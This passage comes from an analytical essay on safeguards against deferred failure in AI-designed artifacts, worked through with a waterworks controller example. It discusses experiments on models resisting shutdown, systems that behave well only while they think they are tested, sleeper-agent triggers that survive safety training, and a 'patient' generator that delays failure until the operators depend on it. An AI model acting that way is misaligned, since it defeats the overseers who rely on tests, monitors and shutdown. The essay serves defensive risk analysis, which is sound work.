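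Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that even clearer instructions could eliminate the resistance to shutdown. They told three leading models how to shut themselves down, which was to keep requesting problems. None resisted, even when told that a more capable system would replace them.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to draw strong conclusions from the results of Schlatter and colleagues. Their task involved no significant harm, and it was one task in a single study. Most of the resistance that remained after the first clarification came from one of the thirteen models. The DeepMind results also suggest that models may resist less when they understand both the request and the reason for it. Thorstad concludes that the experiments offer little support for the claim that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions could cause an existential catastrophe.

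These are good reasons for caution about catastrophe, but the water works only needs to know whether it can rely on a stop command that the controller's own software carries out. For that question, resistance on a harmless maths task is rather worrying, even in a few models. In an emergency, staff may not have time to find the wording that works. The shutdown script was also software that the models could evidently get around, so this kill switch wasn't independent of the artifact. The results support using a separate relay that works regardless of how the controller interprets an instruction.

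A result of 0% resistance to shutdown would not rule out resistance later. A system that intended to resist only when it mattered would comply whenever it thought it was being tested, just as a generator that delays failure beyond 90 days passes a 90-day trial.

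## Keeping the ability to go back

Monitoring, repeated testing, expiry dates and kill switches are meant to catch a deferred failure or stop it before it does harm. Retained reversibility limits the damage if those measures don't work. If the waterworks can still return to its old controller, a failure of the new one on day 200 means a bad week for the town instead of months without safe water.

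As with monitoring, people have to act in time, but the deadline is now the moment when the harm becomes permanent. If L is again the detection delay, U the time the works needs to go back, and P the time from the start of the failure until the harm is permanent, the condition is

L + U < P.

Suppose the controller starts adding too much chlorine, which would corrode the pipes beyond repair in 300 days. The monitor takes 92 days to detect this. If the old controller is still wired up, the works can switch back within a week, with 201 days to spare. If the works has scrapped it, has nobody who can dose by hand and needs nine months to install another, the overdosing lasts about a year and the town has to replace its pipes.

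Removing the artifact doesn't undo its effects. Switching back on day 99 stops the corrosion but doesn't repair the damage already done to the pipes. Some effects can be repaired at some expense, but others, such as deaths, can't. The works therefore has to calculate P separately for each kind of harm.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than its owners need to collect new data and retrain it. In a *high-stakes* situation, even a single error may be unacceptable.

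Let ρ be the most damage one bad decision can do, and k the number of decisions the system makes before a correction takes effect. The damage before correction is at most ρk. If the controller sets a dose every minute and a bad dose costs at most $2, a week of bad doses costs at most about $20,000. The note *low vs high stakes alignment* suggests a delay of one to three months before retraining, and 90 days of bad doses would cost at most about $259,000. The waterworks could survive either loss. But if one command can open the valve far enough to poison the town, ρ is enormous, and correcting the system quickly doesn't help.

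Christiano's formal goal is that over T decisions the system should do worse than a well-behaved one by a total of no more than a constant times ρk√T. A hundred times as many decisions would then allow only ten times the loss, so the allowed loss per decision would shrink.

In a low-stakes setting, nobody has to predict on day 90 what the controller will do on day 200. If it behaves badly when conditions change, its owners can correct it, provided they recognise the bad behaviour. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand, even if no single step is dangerous. Retraining may also fail to correct the controller. In *Sleeper Agents*, standard safety training failed to remove the planted behaviour. Owners who suspect the generator should replace the controller rather than ask for an update.

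The stakes depend on the plant as well as the controller. The valve limiter described earlier reduces ρ, and the holding tank gives people more time to act. Safeguards like these can therefore turn some high-stakes decisions into low-stakes ones, even if nobody learns more about the controller.

### What the works has to keep

To go back within a week, the works needs more than an old controller in a cupboard.

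- The old controller, with its wiring, sensors and software, has to stay in working order. It also has to be able to handle today's flow. A controller built for a town of 40,000 may not cope with 60,000.
- Some staff have to know how to run it, including on night shifts and holidays.
- Spare parts have to be in stock, because the manufacturer may have stopped making them.
- Records have to show the old settings and everything that has changed in the plant since.
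- Staff have to practise switching back, for example by running the plant on the old controller for a week every year.

A busy works will drop practice first, although practice is how it finds out whether the other items are in order. A drill can expose a seized pump or a missing manual, and it measures U. If the last drill took three weeks, the works should not plan for one. Practice also has a drawback when the controller can adapt, because a controller that has kept control of the plant for three years can infer that the drills have stopped.

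### Two hundred days of bad copies

For software and data, going back usually means restoring a backup. If a dormant fault entered the works' computers 200 days ago and the works keeps daily backups for 90 days, every backup contains the fault. Restoring any of them brings the fault back, and if its trigger was a date that has now passed, the restored system may fail at once.

An operator has a clean copy to restore only if it keeps copies for longer than the fault goes undiscovered. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, measures how long intruders in computer networks go undiscovered. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Cases with BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that gives intruders a way back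 in, averaged 393 days.

| Case | Days before discovery or trigger | Clean copies left if the works keeps 90 days' worth |
|---|---|---|
| All intrusions, median | 14 | About 76 |
| Espionage, median | 122 | None |
| The fault in the example | 200 | None |
| BRICKSTORM, average | 393 | None |
| NuGet package MCDbRepository, last change to trigger date | 1,159 | None |

Ninety days of copies would therefore be enough for most intrusions but for fewer than half of the espionage cases. The figures probably understate the problem, since they exclude undiscovered intruders. Keeping copies for longer would not always help. If nobody had read the code of MCDbRepository, every copy in a company's three years of backups could have contained the trigger.

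To know which copies are clean, the works also needs logs that go back to the day the fault entered. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard retention period for logs and considers it too short. Kutscher (2026) adds in *M-Trends 2026* that BRICKSTORM routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up efforts, so restoring one machine may leave the intruder on another.

Keeping older copies need not take much space. Daily copies for ten years would come to about 3,650, while daily copies for 90 days, monthly ones for two years and yearly ones for eight more come to 122. The drawback is that the newest clean copy may be up to a year older than the fault, and it lacks everything recorded after it was made.

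Separating programs from data avoids most of that loss. The works can reinstall its programs from a clean source copy and load only recent readings and settings from the backups. That copy has to predate the generator's work or come from somebody else, because if the generator wrote the trigger into the source code, a fresh build will include it. If the controller has logged false readings for 200 days, no backup contains the true readings for those days.

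Offline archives protect against a different danger, that someone will destroy the copies. According to Mandiant, ransomware groups now look for backups and delete them before demanding money. Mandiant recommends offline or unalterable copies of the most important systems, and an isolated environment where staff can clean and check a system before returning it to service. An unalterable archive also preserves any fault it contains, so the works needs archives that are safe from deletion and old enough to predate the fault.

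### The value of a second choice

A plant that keeps its old controller pays for something it may never use. Economists have a way of valuing the ability to go back. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied irreversible choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published related work the same year. In the usual example, an owner can clear a forest now or wait until they know more about what it is worth. Clearing it is permanent, while waiting leaves both choices open. The gain from being able to decide later is the *option value*, which Arrow and Fisher called *quasi-option value*.

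Suppose the new controller saves the works $300,000 a year over the old one but has a 5% chance of failing in the second year. That failure costs $4 million if the works can't switch back. If the works has kept the old controller, it switches back in time and loses only that year's saving.

| | Old controller scrapped | Old controller kept |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Year 2 if the new controller works (95%) | $300,000 | $300,000 |
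| Year 2 if it fails (5%) | −$4,000,000 | $0 |
| Expected total before upkeep | $385,000 | $585,000 |

The ability to choose between the controllers after seeing what happens is worth $200,000, so the works should keep the old controller if its upkeep costs less than that. A manager who compared averages would scrap it, because the new controller is worth $85,000 more in the second year, even allowing for failure.

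Fisher (1997) shows in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that option value is never negative. Leaving aside upkeep, an extra choice can't hurt, because its owner can ignore it. It has value only if the owner will learn something and still be free to act on it. If the new controller did all $4 million of damage in its first minute, the old one could not prevent any of it, and the $200,000 would disappear.

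Option value is not always the largest item in the calculation, either. OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The works would likewise do well to get the $4 million figure right before estimating option value.

In the two-period model, the owner learns the forest's value at the start of the second period and can then decide for good. The works can't do the same with the new controller, because a year without failures doesn't rule out a trigger set for a later year. So no number of clean years makes it safe to scrap the old controller.

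### Collingridge's dilemma

The works can most easily reverse its decision in the first month, when it knows least about the controller. David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could foresee what cars would do to the air. By the time everybody knew, whole societies depended on them.

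Collingridge called the growing difficulty *entrenchment*. Other technologies adapt to the one in use, so changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups form around the technology and have an interest in keeping it. At the works, these might be the manager who championed the controller and the neighbouring town that now buys its water.

Collingridge thought prediction hopeless, so he advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling list related advice, such as choosing options with low fixed costs and building many small units instead of a few large ones. A works with six small dosing stations, for example, could convert them one at a time.

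Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that someone who can't predict the harms can't decide how much of it to buy. He also points out that its cost is hardest to estimate when a technology is new. This is a good objection to keeping every option open for an entirely new technology. It has less force at the works, where the staff have run the old controller for years, can time a return to it in a drill, and have some idea what a week of unsafe water would cost.

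Deferred failure makes the dilemma worse because a generator can delay the harm until it is too late to change course. The harm from cars, by contrast, appeared as people used them, whether or not there was still time to change course.

### Skills that fade

Bainbridge (1983) explained why operators of automated plants may not be able to take over. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Taking over requires this skill and the ability to diagnose what has gone wrong. But manual skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only watched screens for years may be a beginner again. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on the paper, notes that the situations that require the operator to step in are also the most demanding.

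Recent evidence from AI points the same way, though there is little of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

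That is a large drop for so short a time, perhaps too large for lost skill alone to explain. The examinations were not assigned at random, and the review notes that the mix of patients or the season may have changed. An expert consulted for Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Controlled experiments avoid this problem but mostly study learners. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reviews one with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to an AI tutor raised practice grades by 48%, but after losing access, students scored 17% lower on the exam than those who had never had it. In another experiment, software developers who learned a new programming library with AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who learned without it. According to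 the review, there is little evidence on how long such effects last, and sudden withdrawal may affect motivation as well as ability.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) supports the point about motivation. In a reading comprehension experiment, people who had just lost AI help solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 89% in the control group, and skipped more of them. One session is very unlikely to have weakened their ability to read. The loss of motivation is still a problem for the works, which needs operators who will persist in the first hour after the controller fails.

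Operators' performance while the controller is running says little about how well they would manage without it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their assisted results overestimated how well they would do alone. A manager who judges the night shift by ten smooth years with the new controller would make the same mistake, so a drill without the controller is a better test.

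Skills also fade when no machine replaces them. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* found that novices kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year, though the second figure is very uncertain. If operators lost speed at the same rate every year, which is only a guess, they would keep 44% of the gain after three years and 25% after five. Operators also leave, and if a tenth of the staff left each year, about 35% of those who once ran the old controller would still be there after ten years.

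### Why a patient generator waits for dependence

As staff forget and other systems adapt to the new controller, going back becomes more expensive. Suppose it costs $250,000 at first and doubles every year. If the controller fails, the works either pays this cost or suffers the $4 million loss, whichever is less. With a 5% chance of failure in a given year, the option to go back is worth 5% of the difference between the two.

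| Years after the switch | Cost of going back, and so the loss if the controller fails | Value of being able to go back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $250,000 | $187,500 |
| 1 | $500,000 | $175,000 |
| 2 | $1,000,000 | $150,000 |
| 3 | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $4,000,000 | $0 |

The middle column shows what a generator that wants to do damage gains by failing. The loss doubles every year, which is growth of about 5.9% a month. The hurried generator described earlier needs 6.3% to make waiting worthwhile, so it would do slightly better to fail at once. The patient one needs only 0.1%, so it waits until the fourth year, when the loss stops growing. A generator that wants money is in much the same position, because a sensible works won't pay a ransom larger than the cost of going back.

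Ransomware groups destroy backups before making their demands, rather than waiting for recovery to become harder. Kutscher calls this "recovery denial" and says it leaves victims to choose between paying and rebuilding.

If annual drills and a stock of spare parts hold the cost of going back at $250,000, the patient generator can't gain by waiting for the works to grow more dependent on it. It can fail now and do limited damage, or wait for the works to become careless. If the works never does, the generator gains nothing by waiting. The fallback therefore has some value even in years when nobody uses it. The 5% in the table leaves out this value because it is based on accidental failure.

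An adaptive generator may be as likely to start failing when the works dismisses its last trained operator or sells the old controller as when the trial ends. The works should watch closely for some time after any such step and, if possible, keep signs of it out of anything the controller can read.

### When part of the old system is enough

The obvious objection is that a plant that buys a new controller expects to stop paying for the old one. If the $300,000 saving comes mainly from employing fewer operators, a plant that keeps them all saves very little. A hospital or bank that has rebuilt its work around a new system may be unable to keep the whole of the old one.

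This is a strong objection to a complete fallback, but the waterworks rarely needs one. The fallback only has to keep people safe until a replacement arrives. The simple fixed-dose pump described earlier would waste chlorine and might spoil the taste, but the town could tolerate that for three months if another manufacturer can deliver by then. Having one operator per shift who can run the pump also costs much less than keeping a full crew for the old controller.

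The works could also leave one of its three treatment lines on the old controller permanently. It would lose about a third of the saving, but some staff would use the old controller every day, so the works would need fewer drills, and a third of the water would stay safe if the new controller failed. A third would be enough if it covered drinking water and the hospital.

A partial fallback is not enough when the new system does something essential that the old one can't. If the river has acquired a pollutant that only the new controller can handle, the fixed-dose pump won't protect the town. A fallback is also inadequate if it takes longer to start than the town can wait. In high-stakes cases, even a perfect copy of the old plant comes too late, and the waterworks has to rely on limits that prevent the harmful act.

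Sharing a fallback costs even less, but it protects only against accidents. Suppose 200 waterworks use the same controller and jointly pay for five emergency crews. If each controller fails by chance once in ten years and a crew needs two weeks to restore service, fewer than one crew is in use on average, and five are almost always enough. But if the generator has set every controller to fail on the same date, all 200 waterworks need a crew at once, and 195 of them have to rely on whatever fallback they have kept for themselves.

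## What the safeguards cost together

Suppose the works adopts every safeguard it can: instruments, yearly inspections, an expiry date and an old controller kept in working order. Each may be worth its price, but the works also has to decide whether the new controller is still worth having at their combined cost.

### One sum for one controller

Let B be the controller's yearly benefit. Let M be the yearly cost of monitoring, C of recertification, E of expiry and replacement, and F of the fallback. Let p be the chance of a serious failure in a given year, and D the average damage from such a failure with the safeguards in place. The works should use the controller only if

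B > M + C + E + F + pD.

For a worker who hands a task to an AI, *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) similarly adds up the costs of running the AI, checking its output, and redoing the task when the check finds an error. The works also needs the term pD because its checks may miss a deferred failure altogether.

All amounts here are illustrative. As in the earlier fallback examples, the controller saves $300,000 a year, and a failure costs $250,000 with a working fallback and $4 million without one. If the fallback fails one time in ten, the expected cost of a failure, D, is 0.9 × $250,000 + 0.1 × $4 million, or $625,000.

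| Yearly item | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|
| Monitoring: a separate chlorine sensor and staff time to answer its alarms | $10,000 |
| Recertification: one inspection | $10,000 |
| Expiry: a $200,000 controller and a $100,000 trial every ten years | $30,000 |
| Fallback: the old controller, spare parts and a yearly drill | $60,000 |
| Remaining harm: a 5% chance of losing $625,000 | $31,250 |
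| Total | $141,250 |

The benefit exceeds the total by $158,750, so the works should accept. Without safeguards, the works would pay $20,000 a year for the controller and expect $200,000 a year in damage, leaving a net benefit of $80,000. The safeguards therefore leave the works $78,750 better off in this example.

The $10,000 for monitoring does not cover extra operators. Adding one to every shift would take about five employees, who at $80,000 each would cost $400,000 a year, more than the controller saves. The works can afford them for a 90-day trial, at about $100,000, but not permanently.

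The least reliable figure in the calculation is p, since a clean trial may provide no evidence about a deferred failure. It is more useful to ask how large p could be before the works should refuse. The limit is about 30% a year with all the safeguards and about 6% without the fallback, so the fallback makes the decision depend much less on p, which nobody knows. But if a failure did $100 million of damage before anyone could react, the limit would be about 0.2%, and the works could not confirm that p was that low by watching the controller.

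### Safeguards that need each other

Monitoring and the fallback are of little use separately. If the controller slowly corrodes the pipes, the plant needs both an alarm to reveal the damage and an old controller to switch to.

| Safeguards | Yearly cost | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Monitoring only | $10,000 | $200,000 | $210,000 |
| Fallback only | $60,000 | $200,000 | $260,000 |
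| Both | $70,000 | $31,250 | $101,250 |

A manager who judged the monitoring and the fallback separately would cut both. Keeping the fallback but spending $10,000 less on monitoring would raise the expected total cost by almost $160,000.

A kill switch depends on monitoring in the same way, because staff have to know when to use it. Expiry depends on the fallback, which keeps the town supplied with chlorine when a permission lapses, though the lapse still costs the works some money.

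### When safeguards fail together

Safeguards can also share a weakness. On the night shift, the same operator may answer the alarm, decide whether to use the kill switch and start the old controller. The alarm and the automatic shut-off may rely on the same chlorine sensor. If the contractor services that sensor, helps with the yearly inspection and stocks the spare parts, most of the works' protection depends on the company it is meant to guard against.

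When several failures share one cause, engineers call them a *common-cause failure*. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that these failures can undo the benefit of having several safeguards.

Suppose three devices can each stop an overdose, and each fails 1% of the time when needed. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* describes the simplest correction, which treats a fixed share of each device's failures as coming from a common cause that disables every device at once. With an illustrative share of 10%, all three fail together about one time in a thousand, so multiplying the separate probabilities understates the danger by a factor of about 1,000.

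A fourth device with the same weakness would lower the estimate that assumes independent failures to one in 100 million, but the real figure would stay at about one in a thousand. The works would do better to replace one of the three devices with one that uses a different sensor and comes from a different supplier. Nuclear plants have long dealt with this problem, and according to the NRC, much of the risk from a deficiency often comes from a greater potential for common-cause failure.

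The 10% share describes accidents. An adaptive controller that can tell when the shared sensor is out for repair may fail on that day, and a contractor that built all three devices can disable them together. The frequency of past accidents can't be used to estimate either risk.

### From one controller to two thousand

A works could pay for permanent monitoring from a fixed sum set aside on the first day. At 4% interest, $250,000 pays $10,000 a year forever without reducing the capital. If rising wages increase the cost of monitoring by 2% a year, the works needs $500,000. If they increase it by 4% a year, the same as the interest rate, no fund is large enough.

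Suppose a national water company accepts 100 AI-designed artifacts a year, such as controllers, pumping schedules and leak detectors, and retires none. After 20 years it has 2,000. If monitoring each one costs $10,000 a year, the total is $20 million a year and rises by $1 million every year. If all of that went to staff at $100 an hour, it would pay for about 110 people monitoring full-time.

Expiry after five years would limit the company to 500 artifacts and a yearly bill of $5 million only if the need for each artifact ended too, as it might for a temporary treatment plant. Most towns go on needing chlorine, so the company would have to replace expired artifacts and would still have 2,000 in year 20. That year it would have to test 300 replacements as well as 100 additions. At $100,000 a trial, testing would cost $40 million, compared with $10 million if nothing expired.

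The total for one works also leaves out costs that fall on others, such as the shortage of shared emergency crews when every controller fails on the same day. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that share a risk in this way. In the model, society is better off if the firms move a little more spending from AI capacity to verification than they would choose to themselves. Without the shared risk, they may already be buying too much verification.

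### Code that outgrows its reviewers

Software companies already face a version of this growth. Programmers submit each change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

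| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but that the number that were merged or closed without human review grew to about nine times what it was.

The company noticed no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues looked for those follow-ups only within 7 or 14 days, and they warn that such short-term measures miss later defects, which would include any failure deferred past the window. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its reviewers may have faced more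 strain than most.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the question, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. Developers who couldn't explain or justify their own changes had also become more common. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the software vendor Faros AI, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but spent 91% longer reviewing them.

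An organisation can shift some of this work back to whoever submits the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which reviewers were willing to spend time on AI-written code if it came with a limited scope, a rationale, test results and a person who would answer for it. The works could demand the same from its contractor. This would save inspectors time if the contractor is honest, but a dishonest contractor can supply a convincing rationale and tests that the controller is sure to pass.

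### Letting AI do the watching

AI monitors might cost much less. If one cost $1,000 a year instead of $10,000, the water company would pay $2 million a year for its 2,000 artifacts. It is less clear whether AI monitors would also reduce the staff's workload. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, most developers who used AI for review said it made their reviews faster and better, yet they found it no easier to keep up. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

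Cheap monitors need not be much less accurate than expensive ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two inexpensive classifiers with several language models at grading essays, answers and dialogues that people had already graded. The language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much, but each classifier was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

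The two kinds of judge also made the same mistakes. When one classifier was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Adding a language model as a second monitor would therefore have corrected at most 4% of those errors. Grading essays differs greatly from monitoring a hostile controller, but the result is a reason not to count two AI monitors as two separate safeguards.

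Buying the second monitor from another company may help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. But it also found that more accurate models shared more errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. A company that picks the best model from each supplier may therefore get monitors whose errors overlap more than it expects.

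An AI monitor is also an artifact with its own generator. The works has to trust whoever trained the monitor and make sure the controller cannot send it messages. If one model monitors all 2,000 artifacts, a single blind spot or hidden trigger affects them all.

People can check a sample of the monitor's verdicts. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests about 3/q clean audits before anyone stops reviewing a kind of task, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. This is the same rule as for clean days in a trial. In the paper's test of misplaced trust, reviewers (apparently prompted language models rather than people) checked drafts of which 30% contained an error. When told that the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. On the paper's assumptions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes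 later.

Clean audits, like clean days, are no evidence that a monitor won't stay silent on one chosen day. The works should therefore keep at least one alarm too simple to contain a hidden trigger, such as a relay that closes the valve when a separate sensor passes a fixed limit.

### Simpler, smaller or not at all

The works could avoid part of the cost by accepting only a simpler controller that engineers can prove correct. Such proofs used to take a great deal of labor. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, adds that seL4's 8,700 lines of code needed around 165,000 lines of proof, and that adding a single feature later took about another person-year of proof work.

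AI is greatly reducing the effort needed to produce proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with a core of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. Whenever they changed the code, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. An ordinary program checked all the proofs, so nobody had to trust the agents that wrote them.

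People still had to make sure that the agents were proving the right thing. One theorem about recovering from a power failure assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, which made it worthless. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full, so they learned of it only when an agent brought it up near the end of the project. Their theorems also restrict what the system may do without guaranteeing that it does anything. A similar proof for the works could rule out an overdose and still permit a controller that adds no chlorine.

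The works could also confine the new controller to low-stakes tasks, such as adjusting the dose only slightly around a safe level that a simple pump maintains. The works would save less, but a failure would also do less damage. Finally, it could reject the controller and keep its current system.

The table compares these options using invented figures. The proved controller saves $200,000 a year, costs $60,000 including the proof, and leaves $10,000 of expected harm from mistakes in the specification. The confined controller saves $150,000, costs $30,000, and does $100,000 of damage if it fails.

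| Choice | Yearly gain if p is 5% | Yearly gain if p is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| New controller, no safeguards | $80,000 | −$320,000 |
| New controller, all safeguards | $158,750 | $96,250 |
| Simpler controller with a proof | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| New controller, low-stakes use only | $115,000 | $105,000 |
| Keep the old controller | $0 | $0 |

The full set of safeguards is the best choice if p is below about 10%, and the proved controller is better above that. A works that does not know whether p is 5% or 15% has a good reason to choose the proved controller, since it gives up less than $30,000 a year if p turns out to be low. This assumes a simple controller can do most of the new controller's job. If only the new controller can remove a dangerous pollutant, the benefit B includes the illnesses it prevents, and declining it may be the most harmful choice.

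### Ordinary upkeep or a lost benefit

One can see these safeguards as ordinary maintenance. A careful works would buy a sensor, an annual inspection and a replacement every ten years for any controller, however much it trusted the maker. In the example, these cost $40,000 of the $110,000 the works spends each year before any failure. It spends the other $70,000, less than a quarter of the saving, on the trial and the fallback because it suspects the generator. Hospitals pay for backup power on similar reasoning and still find mains electricity worth using.

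The opposing case is that the safeguards use up the savings the artifact was supposed to provide. If a controller is attractive because it replaces skilled operators, the saving may disappear when the safeguards require skilled operators. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this conflict will get worse, because computing power makes automation cheaper while slow feedback and scarce expertise make verification more expensive. It also predicts that firms will respond by using unverified work rather than slowing down. The software company that He and colleagues studied did something similar when it let more and more changes bypass human review.

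The maintenance view seems right for a single controller with a limited valve and a working fallback. It is much less convincing for an organisation that accepts more artifacts every year, because people who can judge them are then scarce, and money does not produce more of them quickly. The organisation may also stop paying for the safeguards long before their costs exceed the benefit, since skipping a drill saves money at once and usually does no visible harm. Before accepting the controller, the works should therefore make sure it can still fund the sensor, the spare parts and the drills in year ten.
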